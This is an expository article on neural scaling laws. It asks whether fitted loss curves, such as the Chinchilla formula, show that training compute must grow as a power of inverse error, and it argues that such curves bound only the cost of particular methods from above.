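# Neural scaling laws and the compute cost of accuracy: does compute have to grow as a power of inverse error?

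## Background: test loss, compute and the assumption in question

Neural scaling laws are curves that researchers fit to the results of training runs. They relate the test loss of a neural network, a measure of how badly it predicts data held back from training, to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of arithmetic spent on training, or compute. Over wide ranges the loss falls roughly as a power of each. Developers use the curves to predict an expensive run from cheap ones. The same curves also serve as evidence for a more general claim about the price of accuracy:

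C(ε) ≥ c·ε^(−p)

Here ε is the error, the gap between a model and its target. C(ε) is the least compute with which any method can reach that error, p > 0 is the cost exponent, and c > 0 is a constant. The assumption is that no choice of network or training method can bring the error down to ε with fewer than c·ε^(−p) operations.

A fitted curve shows only that certain networks, trained in a certain way, reached error ε after about that many operations. Saying that compute "must" grow this way adds a claim about every other method, including those nobody has tried. It is easy to move from the first claim to the second in ordinary speech. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord says of an early OpenAI curve that for each halving of the remaining error "you have to put in a million times as much compute", and adds that developers did once increase compute by that much. But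 his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) ends by acknowledging that someone may find a learning architecture with much stronger returns to scale. Others have gone further than Ord. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) mentions people who have come to suspect that every learning curve is a power law, regardless of the task or the learning method.

### Test loss and its floor

A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy test loss is the average of these losses over held-out text, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token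 equal probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14 percent, on the correct token.

No language model can reach zero test loss, because text is not fully predictable. For example, many words can follow "she ordered a". *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) splits the cross-entropy loss L into two parts. The first is the entropy of the data, which no model can remove. This is the irreducible loss, or floor, written E. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This is the reducible loss, L − E, which is ε for a language model.

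Researchers estimate the floor as a constant in the fitted curve rather than observing it directly, and some estimates are much better than others. For images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues got 3.12 nats per token from the curve against model size and 3.13 from the curve against compute, which is reassuring. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate, even with data from the largest models of the time.

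### Parameters, tokens and compute

Write N for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), D for the number of training tokens, and C for the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For the transformer, the architecture behind most of these measurements, a simple formula links the three:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues get the factor of six by counting operations per parameter. To process one token, the network does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The formula omits some computation that grows with the length of the input text, but this was small for the models they studied. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared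 the formula with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. By the formula, training their own large model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is a very good accounting rule, but it assumes one procedure, in which every parameter helps process every token and training uses backward passes. Some networks activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, let N count only the active ones. The definition of C therefore assumes a particular method before anyone fits a curve.

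### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Suppose the reducible loss follows ε = A·X^(−α), where X is N, D or C. Taking logarithms gives

log ε = log A − α·log X,

a straight line with slope −α on axes where equal distances stand for equal factors. The converse holds too: a constant slope on such axes integrates back to a power law. A tenfold increase in X multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α). With α = 0.05 the factor is 0.89, so ten times the resource removes 11 percent of the reducible loss; with α = 0.34 it removes a little over half.

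The curve is straight only in the middle. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing and the curve is flat. At the other end, the total loss levels off at the floor, and only the reducible part can keep falling in a straight line. Zhao and Ren therefore treat an exponent as a description of one family of models over the range the runs covered.

### The fitted laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu made the first broad measurement in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained versions of strong models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of the data, roughly doubling the subset size at each step over two to three orders of magnitude. At each step they searched for the model size that did best. The work used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four domains, error fell as a power of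 the amount of data, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35, while most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures lowered the constant c without changing the exponent.

Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, then measured transformer language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When the other resources were not the bottleneck, test loss fell as N^(−0.076) with parameters, D^(−0.095) with training tokens and C^(−0.050) with compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. They fitted no floor, although they noted that one must exist because the entropy of language is not zero. Their exponents therefore describe the total loss and are not directly comparable with exponents for reducible loss.

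Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and fitted all the final losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The purpose of the fit was to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. The earlier work had used the same schedule length for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a shorter schedule.

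Chinchilla, the test model, used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and did better across a wide range of tasks. In the formula, the gain comes from the data term, which falls from 0.25 nats for Gopher to 0.16 for Chinchilla, while the parameter term rises from about 0.05 to 0.08. The predicted loss drops from 1.99 to 1.94. Gopher evidently used more compute than its loss required, even compared with transformers trained in nearly the same way.

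The formula is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, presents it together with C ≈ 6ND, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the same form to a partial reconstruction of the original data. To fit a single curve against compute, researchers use a shorter version, such as the floor plus a·C^(−b) that Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fit in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues describes their full data set well but forecasts held-out runs less and less accurately as the gap in compute widens. Why cross-entropy should fall as a power law at all "remains unclear", according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), though several models derive such curves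 from assumptions about the data.

### Three parts of the error

Reducible loss has more than one cause. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) illustrate this with a one-variable curve fit in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. The learner fits n noisy measurements of the S-shaped function tanh x with a sum of the first p Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of increasing degree.

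With p = 2 the fit is a straight line, which can't match the S shape of tanh even with unlimited clean data. The gap between tanh and the best straight line is the approximation error. With a larger p the family contains a curve very close to tanh, but the learner has only n noisy points, and the polynomial that best fits those points is not the one closest to tanh. As p approaches n, the fitted polynomial bends to follow the noise. The extra error from fitting the noisy sample is the estimation error. If the learner finds the coefficients by gradient descent, which improves them in small steps, and stops after ten steps, the coefficients have not yet reached the best fit to the sample. This adds an optimization error.

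Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, set out this three-part split in general form. Let f* be the perfect predictor, f_F the best one in the chosen family, f_n the one that best fits the sample, and f̃_n the one at which training stopped. Then, on average over samples,

L(f̃_n) − L(f*) = [L(f_F) − L(f*)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(f̃_n) − L(f_n)]

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds by construction. It is useful because different changes reduce each of the three brackets. A larger family lowers the approximation error, typically raises the estimation error, and takes more time. More examples lower the estimation error but also take more time. Stopping earlier saves time but raises the optimization error. A larger family does not always raise the estimation error, which matters for large networks. In the polynomial example, the test error peaks when p equals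 n and then falls as p keeps rising, so past that point extra parameters can help even with the same data.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived their formula from a split of this kind. E is the loss of the perfect predictor, and A/N^α is the approximation error of the best transformer with N parameters. B/D^β covers estimation and optimization error together, since each run passes over its data about once and never reaches the best fit. Most theorems about how many parameters a network needs concern only the approximation error, in effect assuming that the best network of each size is available without training. In the fit, approximation error accounts for 0.08 of Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25, or about a third. This attribution depends on the form of the fit, because nobody can find the best possible 70-billion-parameter transformer and measure its loss. Theorems also tend to measure ε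 differently, as a squared error or as the largest error over all inputs, and an exponent in one measure need not carry over to another.

### Bounds on cost, and how fast cost can grow

An upper bound on the compute needed to reach error ε is an amount with which some method reaches it. A single successful training run establishes an upper bound for the error it reached. A lower bound is an amount below which no method succeeds. No number of training runs can establish one, because a method that nobody has run may need less compute. If C_fit(ε) is the compute that a fitted curve gives for error ε, the runs support C(ε) ≤ C_fit(ε) over the range they covered. The assumption that compute must grow as a power of inverse error requires a lower bound on C(ε) instead.

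The field's vocabulary can hide this. Kaplan and colleagues call the compute in their main law C_min, or "minimum" compute. This is their estimate of the compute their own training procedure would have used with very small batches, the groups of examples processed between updates. It is a minimum only over batch sizes, so it doesn't bound the compute other procedures would need.

Mathematicians usually prove lower bounds for a function class, a set of possible targets that share a property such as smoothness. Such a bound typically shows that, for any method, at least one target in the class requires at least a certain amount of resources. A particular target, such as human text, may require far less than the worst target in its class. The bound may also apply only to certain methods. Zhao and Ren give matching upper and lower bounds for approximating smooth functions by a separate polynomial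 in each cell of a regular grid, but they note that the match applies to that kind of approximation and that deep or adaptive constructions can have different rates.

Bounds on compute also differ in how fast they grow as the error ε shrinks. A polylogarithmic bound is a fixed power of log(1/ε), so halving the error raises it only slightly. A polynomial bound has the form (1/ε)^p for a fixed p, so halving the error multiplies it by 2^p. Halving the error squares an exponential bound such as 2^(1/ε).

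| Growth | Formula | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polylogarithmic | (log₂ 1/ε)² | 11 | 44 | 99 |
| Polynomial, p = 2 | (1/ε)² | 100 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| Polynomial, p = 20 | (1/ε)^20 | 10^20 | 10^40 | 10^60 |
| Exponential | 2^(1/ε) | about 10^3 | about 10^30 | about 10^301 |

Even for a single problem, how fast compute grows can depend on which error is measured. Bottou and Bousquet consider models that are linear in their parameters, under assumptions that make the optimization well behaved. They show that gradient descent needs at most a number of steps proportional to log(1/ρ) to come within ρ of the best fit to a fixed sample. Their upper bound on the time needed to reach a small excess error ε on new data is polynomial in 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, because a smaller ε also requires a larger sample.

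The assumption C(ε) ≥ c·ε^(−p) rules out compute that grows only polylogarithmically in 1/ε. It allows exponential growth, which overtakes any power of 1/ε once ε is small enough. With p = 20, the reciprocal of Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050, 2^(1/ε) overtakes ε^(−p) only near ε = 0.007, so the power law gives the higher compute at every error in the table except the smallest.

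## Turning a fitted loss curve into a cost formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the loss for a model of size N trained on D tokens. A cost formula instead gives the compute needed to reach a target error. Many pairs of N and D reach the same loss with different amounts of compute, so the first step in deriving the cost formula is to find the pair that uses the least. Until the discussion turns to other measures of error, ε is the reducible loss L − E, in nats.

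### The cheapest way to reach a target loss

Fix the compute C. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N), and the reducible loss depends on N alone:

ε(N) = A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The first term falls as the model grows. The second rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives the condition

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

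*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra. With G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), the solution is

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = G^(−1)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

Putting these back into the loss makes both terms fall as the same power of compute:

ε = K·C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Solving for C gives the cost formula:

C = (K/ε)^p, with p = 1/α + 1/β

Here K = 6^(1/p)·A·G^(−α)·(1 + α/β), and the constant c in front of ε^(−p) is K^p.

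The exponent p is the sum 1/α + 1/β because compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Halving both terms multiplies compute by about 91, or 2^6.5, so p is about 6.5.

With these values, the lowest reducible loss attainable with Chinchilla's compute of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP is 0.240 nats, from a model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 0.247 nats for Chinchilla's actual 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Using a model about twice the optimal size therefore raised the loss only slightly, and the optimal allocation would have reached 0.247 nats with about a sixth less compute. Halving the reducible loss from 0.240 to 0.120 nats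 would take about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 90 times Chinchilla's compute.

The exponents are not certain to two decimal places. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, recovered 245 of the original runs from a published figure for *Chinchilla Scaling*. They dropped five outliers whose models had very little training data for their size and refitted the same formula, getting α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, p is about 5.6, and halving the error takes 49 times the compute. With the five outliers included, β rises to 0.452, p falls to about 5.1, and halving the error takes 35 times the compute. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values.

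The early stop also explains why their published error bars were so narrow. Their interval for the model-size exponent, β/(α+β), was only 0.001 wide. By the replication's estimate, an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers 115 points from the figure by a separate method and gets an interval about 0.045 wide, close to the replication's. In the replication, α and β each have a standard error of 0.02, and changing either by that much moves p by about 0.15.

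Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that both exponents are one third for current language models, for reasons that depend little on the details of the data. If so, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), p is exactly 6, and halving the error takes 64 times the compute. They found that this fits well both the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and Farseer, a separate collection of language model runs.

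### The cost of running the model

Training happens once, but the trained model uses compute for every token it processes. Each token needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2N operations regardless of the number of training tokens. Along the compute-optimal line, the reducible loss ε falls as N^(−α), so the compute per token grows as ε^(−1/α). With α = 0.34, 1/α is about 2.9, and halving ε takes 7.7 times as much compute per token.

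Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one for longer than is optimal, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls deliberate overtraining. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a model half the optimal size reaches the same loss with 2.4 times as many tokens. Training then takes about 21 percent more compute, and each later use takes half as much. The model can only shrink so far, because A/N^α has to stay below ε however much data there is. At the fitted values, the limit is about a tenth of the optimal size. Overtraining can therefore reduce the constant in the formula for running compute by a factor of up to about ten, but the exponent stays at 1/α.

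### What the floor does to the exponent

The cost formula depends on subtracting the right floor from the total loss. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals the slope of the reducible loss multiplied by ε/L, the share of the loss that is still reducible. This share shrinks as models improve, so the total loss curve flattens.

On log-log axes, the reducible loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has a constant slope of −0.154 against compute, which gives a cost exponent of about 6.5. The slope of total loss along the same curve changes from about −0.067 at 10^19 FLOP to −0.019 at Chinchilla's compute. Fitting a straight line to total loss near each of those points and inverting it would give cost exponents of 15 and 52. Near 2 × 10^20 FLOP the slope is −0.050, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues reported for total loss on different text. Much of the gap between their cost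 exponent of 20 and the 6.5 can therefore come from leaving out the irreducible loss.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested the effect of leaving out the floor on six models from Pythia, a public series of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. The omission changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They warn that the exponent can easily come out at less than half its correct value. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that handle both images and text, repeats its fits with a range of assumed floors. Lowering the floor lowers every exponent. The ranking of the two designs on the multimodal task stays the same, but the exponents and any point where the extrapolated curves would cross are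 less stable.

Two published estimates of the loss floor E, fitted to the same Chinchilla runs, imply very different compute requirements. Unrounded, E is 1.6934 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit and 1.8172 in the Epoch AI replication. A model with a total loss of 1.95 nats therefore has a reducible loss of 0.26 by the original fit and 0.13 by the replication. With each fit's own exponent, reducing the total loss to 1.90 would take about 4 times the compute by the original fit and about 14 times by the replication. Reducing it from 1.95 to 1.80 would take about 290 times the compute by the original fit, but no amount of compute would be enough by the replication, because 1.80 is below its floor.

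The replication has the smaller exponent but implies that the same improvement takes more compute. A cost exponent is therefore of little use without the floor from the same fit, and comparing exponents from fits with different floors can give the wrong answer about which fit implies more compute.

A training run gives only an upper bound on the loss floor E, because it doesn't show how far below its own loss the floor lies. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte from public models, the best of which, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. The paper varies E between these two values to see how much its results depend on the floor. Across that range, the remaining possible improvement for Kimi-K2-Base goes from 0.044 bits per byte to zero.

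As a separate check, Qiu and colleagues trained transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict image data, each for its compute-optimal time. They then subtracted a floor from each loss curve and rescaled the curves so that they all ended at the same point. With the fitted floor, the curves for all model sizes almost exactly coincided, but with values far from it they didn't. This is expected if the loss is a sum of powers, because model size then cancels out of the rescaled curve only when the floor is right. Using whole loss curves rather than just their endpoints makes the test more sensitive, but it still assumes the power-law form.

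### Measuring the error differently

The exponent also depends on what ε measures. For a language model, the reducible loss is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Someone might care instead about the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to any set of next tokens. It runs from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the two:

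total variation ≤ √(divergence/2)

Because the square root is concave, the same inequality holds for averages over many contexts. To guarantee an average total variation distance of at most δ, it is enough to bring the reducible loss down to 2δ². Putting this into the cost formula gives

C = (K/(2δ²))^p = (K/2)^p·δ^(−2p)

The exponent has doubled from 6.5 to 13, so halving δ now takes 91², or about 8,300, times the compute. If the reducible loss is 0.25 nats, the average distance is guaranteed to be at most 0.35. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires a reducible loss of 0.02 nats, which by the formula takes about 14 million times as much compute.

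The doubled exponent applies to the guaranteed bound on total variation distance, but the actual distance may shrink faster. If the truth is a fair coin and the model gives heads a probability of 1/2 + δ, the distance is δ and the divergence is about 2δ² for small δ, so the distance does scale as the square root of the divergence. But if a model is perfect in most contexts and wrong by a fixed amount in a small fraction of them, the divergence and the distance both shrink in proportion to that fraction, and the compute exponent stays at p for both.

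Some other conversions are exact. Converting squared error to its square root, the root-mean-square error, always doubles the exponent in the cost formula, and converting nats to bits changes only the constant. A loss curve can't be converted to the largest error over all inputs without further assumptions, because a model can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong on a rare input. Test scores are harder still. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a score with a threshold can jump while the loss falls smoothly, and that a multiple-choice test can reach its ceiling while the loss is still improving.

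### Disputes over the shape of the curve

The inversion assumed that the loss is a sum of one term for parameters and one for data. In such a sum, the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this by estimating the slopes of the loss surface directly from training runs. They found that the two resources do interact: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects add up to. Their alternative raises the sum to a power k:

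L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k = 1 gives back the additive formula. The allocation that uses the least compute satisfies the same condition as before, since raising the sum to a positive power doesn't move its minimum. The compute exponent becomes p = (1/k)·(1/α + 1/β).

They fitted both formulas to Farseer's 404 runs and to their own SK-Grid, which has 134 runs with models of up to 4.9 billion parameters. The table shows the exponents derived from these fits alongside those for the Chinchilla runs.

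| Runs and formula | Floor E | p | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, additive, original fit | 1.69 | 6.5 | 91 times |
| Chinchilla, additive, refit | 1.82 | 5.6 | 49 times |
| SK-Grid, additive | 1.75 | 6.2 | 72 times |
| SK-Grid, with k = 0.31 | 1.14 | 9.5 | about 740 times |
| Farseer, additive | 0.45 | 7.9 | about 230 times |
| Farseer, with k = 0.41 | 0.03 | 13.9 | about 15,000 times |

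The last column exaggerates the disagreement, because a lower floor leaves more loss above it to halve. On SK-Grid, lowering the total loss from 2.5 to 2.3, which is within the range of the runs, takes about 7 times the compute by the additive fit and about 5 times by the fit with k. The fits differ much more outside that range. Lowering the loss from 2.5 to 1.9 takes about 20,000 times the compute by the additive fit and about 260 times by the fit with k, even though the fit with k has the larger exponent.

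The evidence for the new form is good but uneven. On the three largest SK-Grid runs, which Videau and colleagues had kept out of the fit, it cut the average prediction error from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On the largest Farseer runs it was barely better than the additive form. On the original Chinchilla data, the fitted k was close enough to 1 that the two forms predicted about equally well. Videau and colleagues don't treat the floor of 0.03 as reliable, because none of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off. The data therefore determine the total loss but not how it divides between a constant and a slowly falling term. Liu and Gore fitted Farseer with both exponents fixed at one third, which brings p for these runs down to 6. Fits to the Farseer runs have therefore given cost exponents of 6, 7.9 and 13.9.

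Even when the formula is fixed, its constants can remain uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) kept the additive form and searched for values of its five constants that fit the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They did this for four real collections of training runs and extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute. The most and least favorable fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit, leaving a fitting error 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. A better search does not always remove the ambiguity. On an artificial data set, two fits within 1 percent of the provable optimum still differed by a factor of about 75.

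The fitted slope also depends on the range chosen. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their compute-optimal points and got different slopes, but left this curvature for future work. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) splits each of its fitting ranges in two and finds a smaller slope in the later half every time, even though each half covers only about a doubling of training and the fit over the full range looked excellent. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a single power law plus a floor misses the curvature at both ends of the range, and the exponent depends on the floor assumed.

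*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single power with a curve whose slope can change at any number of break points, and adds terms for overfitting and for settings such as the learning rate. The paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolation than the additive form over a wide range of tasks. If the reducible loss falls with slope c₀ before a break and c₀ + c₁ after it, the cost exponent is 1/c₀ before the break and 1/(c₀ + c₁) after it. No single p then describes how compute grows, and runs well below a break are little help in estimating the compute needed above it.

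In part of their work, Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network, trained on the Chinchilla data to predict loss from N and D. Its error on held-out runs was close to half that of the additive formula. The resulting compute curve gives p of about 6.2, compared with 5.6 from their additive fit. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) survey such choices across the field and conclude that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the fitted law.

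These disputes often matter little for predicting the next training run. The competing curves agree closely where there are data, and a developer can test them by leaving the largest runs out of the fit and checking how well the curves predict them. The disputes matter much more for a general claim about how much compute accuracy requires, because that depends on the exponent as ε becomes small, where there are no runs.

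### From a cost achieved to a cost required

Even if researchers knew the shape of the curve and the exact value of p, the formula would describe the cost of only one family of methods. The minimization finds the best N and D for a fixed architecture, optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) and source of data. Loss is also an average over one distribution of text. Zhao and Ren point out that moving to another distribution or training procedure can change both the floor and the slope.

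Some evidence suggests that the training method affects the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, compared optimizers on random-feature regression, a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. In the setting they consider closest to natural language, the exponent for model size was about 0.12 with plain gradient descent and about 0.31 with a method that rescales each step using the geometry of the problem. If only model size had to grow, halving the error would take about 320 times as many parameters with gradient descent and about 9 times as many with the rescaling method. In small transformers, Barkeshli and colleagues saw the exponent for model size rise from about 0.35 to about 0.5 when they changed the rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, though they call the evidence preliminary.

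*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) suggests the opposite. In its one-layer model, seven optimizers all reached a data exponent of one third once tuned, and differed only in the constant. The two results could both be right, because they come from different simplified problems and one concerns model size while the other concerns data. Neither establishes what happens in large language models. The one-third result is also not a limit on other methods: the paper states that its finding "does not bound how fast future models can scale". Hoffmann and colleagues likewise urged future work to raise the exponents they had reported.

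A fitted exponent can imply a cost far from the least possible, even in a simple case. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. At each step the walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbor, and the model predicts which one. The loss closely followed a power law in both parameters and data, with average exponents of about 1.03 and 0.75. In the additive formula these give p of about 2.3, so halving the error takes about 5 times the compute.

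But a much simpler method can also learn a random walk. It counts how often each point follows each other point and uses the frequencies as probabilities. The paper shows that this method's excess loss falls as 1/D. Counting takes a fixed number of operations per step, so its compute grows only as 1/ε, which is a cost exponent of 1. Treating the transformers' curve as the least possible compute would therefore overstate the exponent by more than a factor of two. Counting works here because each step depends only on the one before. Language has no such simple rule, but its loss curves cannot show whether some other structure would allow a method that needs less compute.

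If the fitted curve held for every small ε, the least possible compute C(ε) would be at most (K/ε)^p. Any valid lower bound of the form c·ε^(−q) would then have q no larger than p, because otherwise, for small enough ε, the bound would exceed the compute that some method actually uses. The curve is equally compatible with C(ε) growing as 1/ε, or only as a power of log(1/ε).

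## Polynomial and exponential readings of the same curves

Inverting a fitted loss curve gives compute as a power of the inverse error 1/ε, which is polynomial growth. Many writers still say that accuracy takes "exponentially" more compute, often citing the same curves. They may mean that compute is exponential in percentage points of a benchmark score, in the number of correct digits, or in 1/ε. Of these, only the last grows faster than every power law as the error shrinks.

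### Three meanings of "exponential"

Suppose that a model's accuracy Q on some benchmark, in percentage points, rises by b points whenever compute grows tenfold. Then

Q = Q₀ + b·log₁₀ C, so C = 10^((Q − Q₀)/b)

and compute is exponential in Q. But a score can't go above 100, and the formula gives a finite amount of compute for a perfect score. Taken literally, it makes the last stretch toward zero error cheaper than any power law would.

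An error of ε = 10^(−k) means roughly k correct decimal digits. Putting this into C = c·ε^(−p) gives

C = c·10^(pk)

so each extra digit multiplies compute by 10^p. This is the power law itself, with the error on a logarithmic scale. It holds for small exponents as well as large ones: with p = 2, each digit takes 100 times the compute. Some methods do much better. Bisection, which finds where a function crosses zero by repeatedly halving an interval, needs only about 3.3 steps per digit.

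If compute is exponential in 1/ε, then C = a·10^(b/ε). In terms of digits the second factor is 10^(b·10^k), an exponential of an exponential.

The table compares the three, with constants chosen so that reducing the error from 20 to 10 percent takes ten times the compute in each case.

| Compute is exponential in | 20% to 10% error | 10% to 1% | 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of accuracy | 10 times | 8 times | 1.2 times |
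| Correct digits (a power law, p = 3.3) | 10 times | 2,100 times | 2,100 times |
| 1/ε | 10 times | 10^18 times | 10^180 times |

Someone who had measured only models with errors between 10 and 20 percent would have trouble telling these apart, especially with noisy data.

### Estimates from published models

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, reviewed 1,058 papers to estimate how much compute better results had taken. They began with a heuristic argument for a fourth power, where ε is the root-mean-square error:

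1. The error from learning on n examples falls no faster than 1/√n, so reaching ε takes at least about 1/ε² examples.
2. The network has at least as many parameters as examples.
3. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as n², or ε^(−4).

The second step was reasonable for image classifiers of the time. NoisyStudent, then among the best, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. Large language models use a different ratio. Chinchilla, for example, trained on 20 tokens for every parameter. The fourth power can still hold if developers keep the ratio at 20, because compute then grows as the square of the data (0.3D²). But they could instead keep the model size fixed. Compute would then grow only in proportion to D, which gives an exponent of 2 as long as the model is large enough to reach ε.

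Thompson and colleagues simulated a case where compute can grow more slowly than the fourth power of 1/ε. The target depends on 10 of 1,000 possible inputs. A model restricted to those 10 reached a given accuracy with 15 examples. A model using all 1,000 needed 1,500 examples, or 175 with a method that favors using few inputs. The restricted model has ten parameters however small ε becomes, so its compute grows as ε^(−2). The fourth power therefore applies to flexible models that grow with their data and is not a lower bound for other methods.

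For 51 published models tested on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, a line fitted to the logarithm of error rate against the logarithm of compute has a slope of −0.11. Inverting the slope gives compute growing as about the ninth power of inverse error, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 13.9 for the exponent. The compute is for one pass through the network, not for training. A second fit, meant to track the best models at each level of compute, gave an eleventh power.

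Compute explained only 43 percent of the variance, and with that much scatter the exponent depends on which variable the line predicts. In a linear fit of two variables, the product of the slopes for predicting y from x and x from y equals the share of variance explained. Predicting compute from error with the same 51 models would therefore give a slope of −0.43/0.11, or an exponent of about 3.9 rather than 9. The first fit describes the typical error at a given compute and the second describes the typical compute at a given error, but neither describes the least compute needed to reach a given error.

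For other tasks, few papers reported compute per pass, so Thompson and colleagues used the capacity of the training hardware multiplied by the time it ran. This gave exponents of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering, and around 50 for object detection, translation and finding names in text. The exponents near 50 come from 13 to 33 models per task, and small changes in the slope change them a lot. A slope of −0.02 gives an exponent of 50, while a slope of −0.03 gives 33.

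They also found an exponential form plausible and projected the compute needed for future targets under both forms. The table shows the projected increases in compute over the best models of 2020.

| Benchmark | Fall in error rate | Polynomial | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 11.5% to 5% | 10^5 times | 10^13 times |
| ImageNet (images) | 11.5% to 1% | 10^14 times | 10^106 times |
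| SQuAD 1.1 (questions) | 4.6% to 1% | 10^5 times | 10^27 times |
| MS COCO (objects) | 46.7% to 10% | 10^30 times | 10^92 times |

The exponential projections are exponential in 1/error. For ImageNet, the projected compute grows by a factor of about 10^1.16 for each unit increase in 1/error, from 11.5 percent error down to 1 percent. But the exponential regression in the paper's supplement is exponential in percentage points, with an error rate of 0.31 − 0.06·log₁₀ C, so going from 11.5 to 1 percent would take only about 56 times the compute. The regression uses compute per pass and the projections use training hardware, but that difference can't account for a gap of 104 orders of magnitude. The exponential regression explained 36 percent of the variance in the error rate, and the power law explained 43 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the error rate. These are shares of different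 quantities, so they don't settle which form is better, and neither supports growth that is exponential in 1/error.

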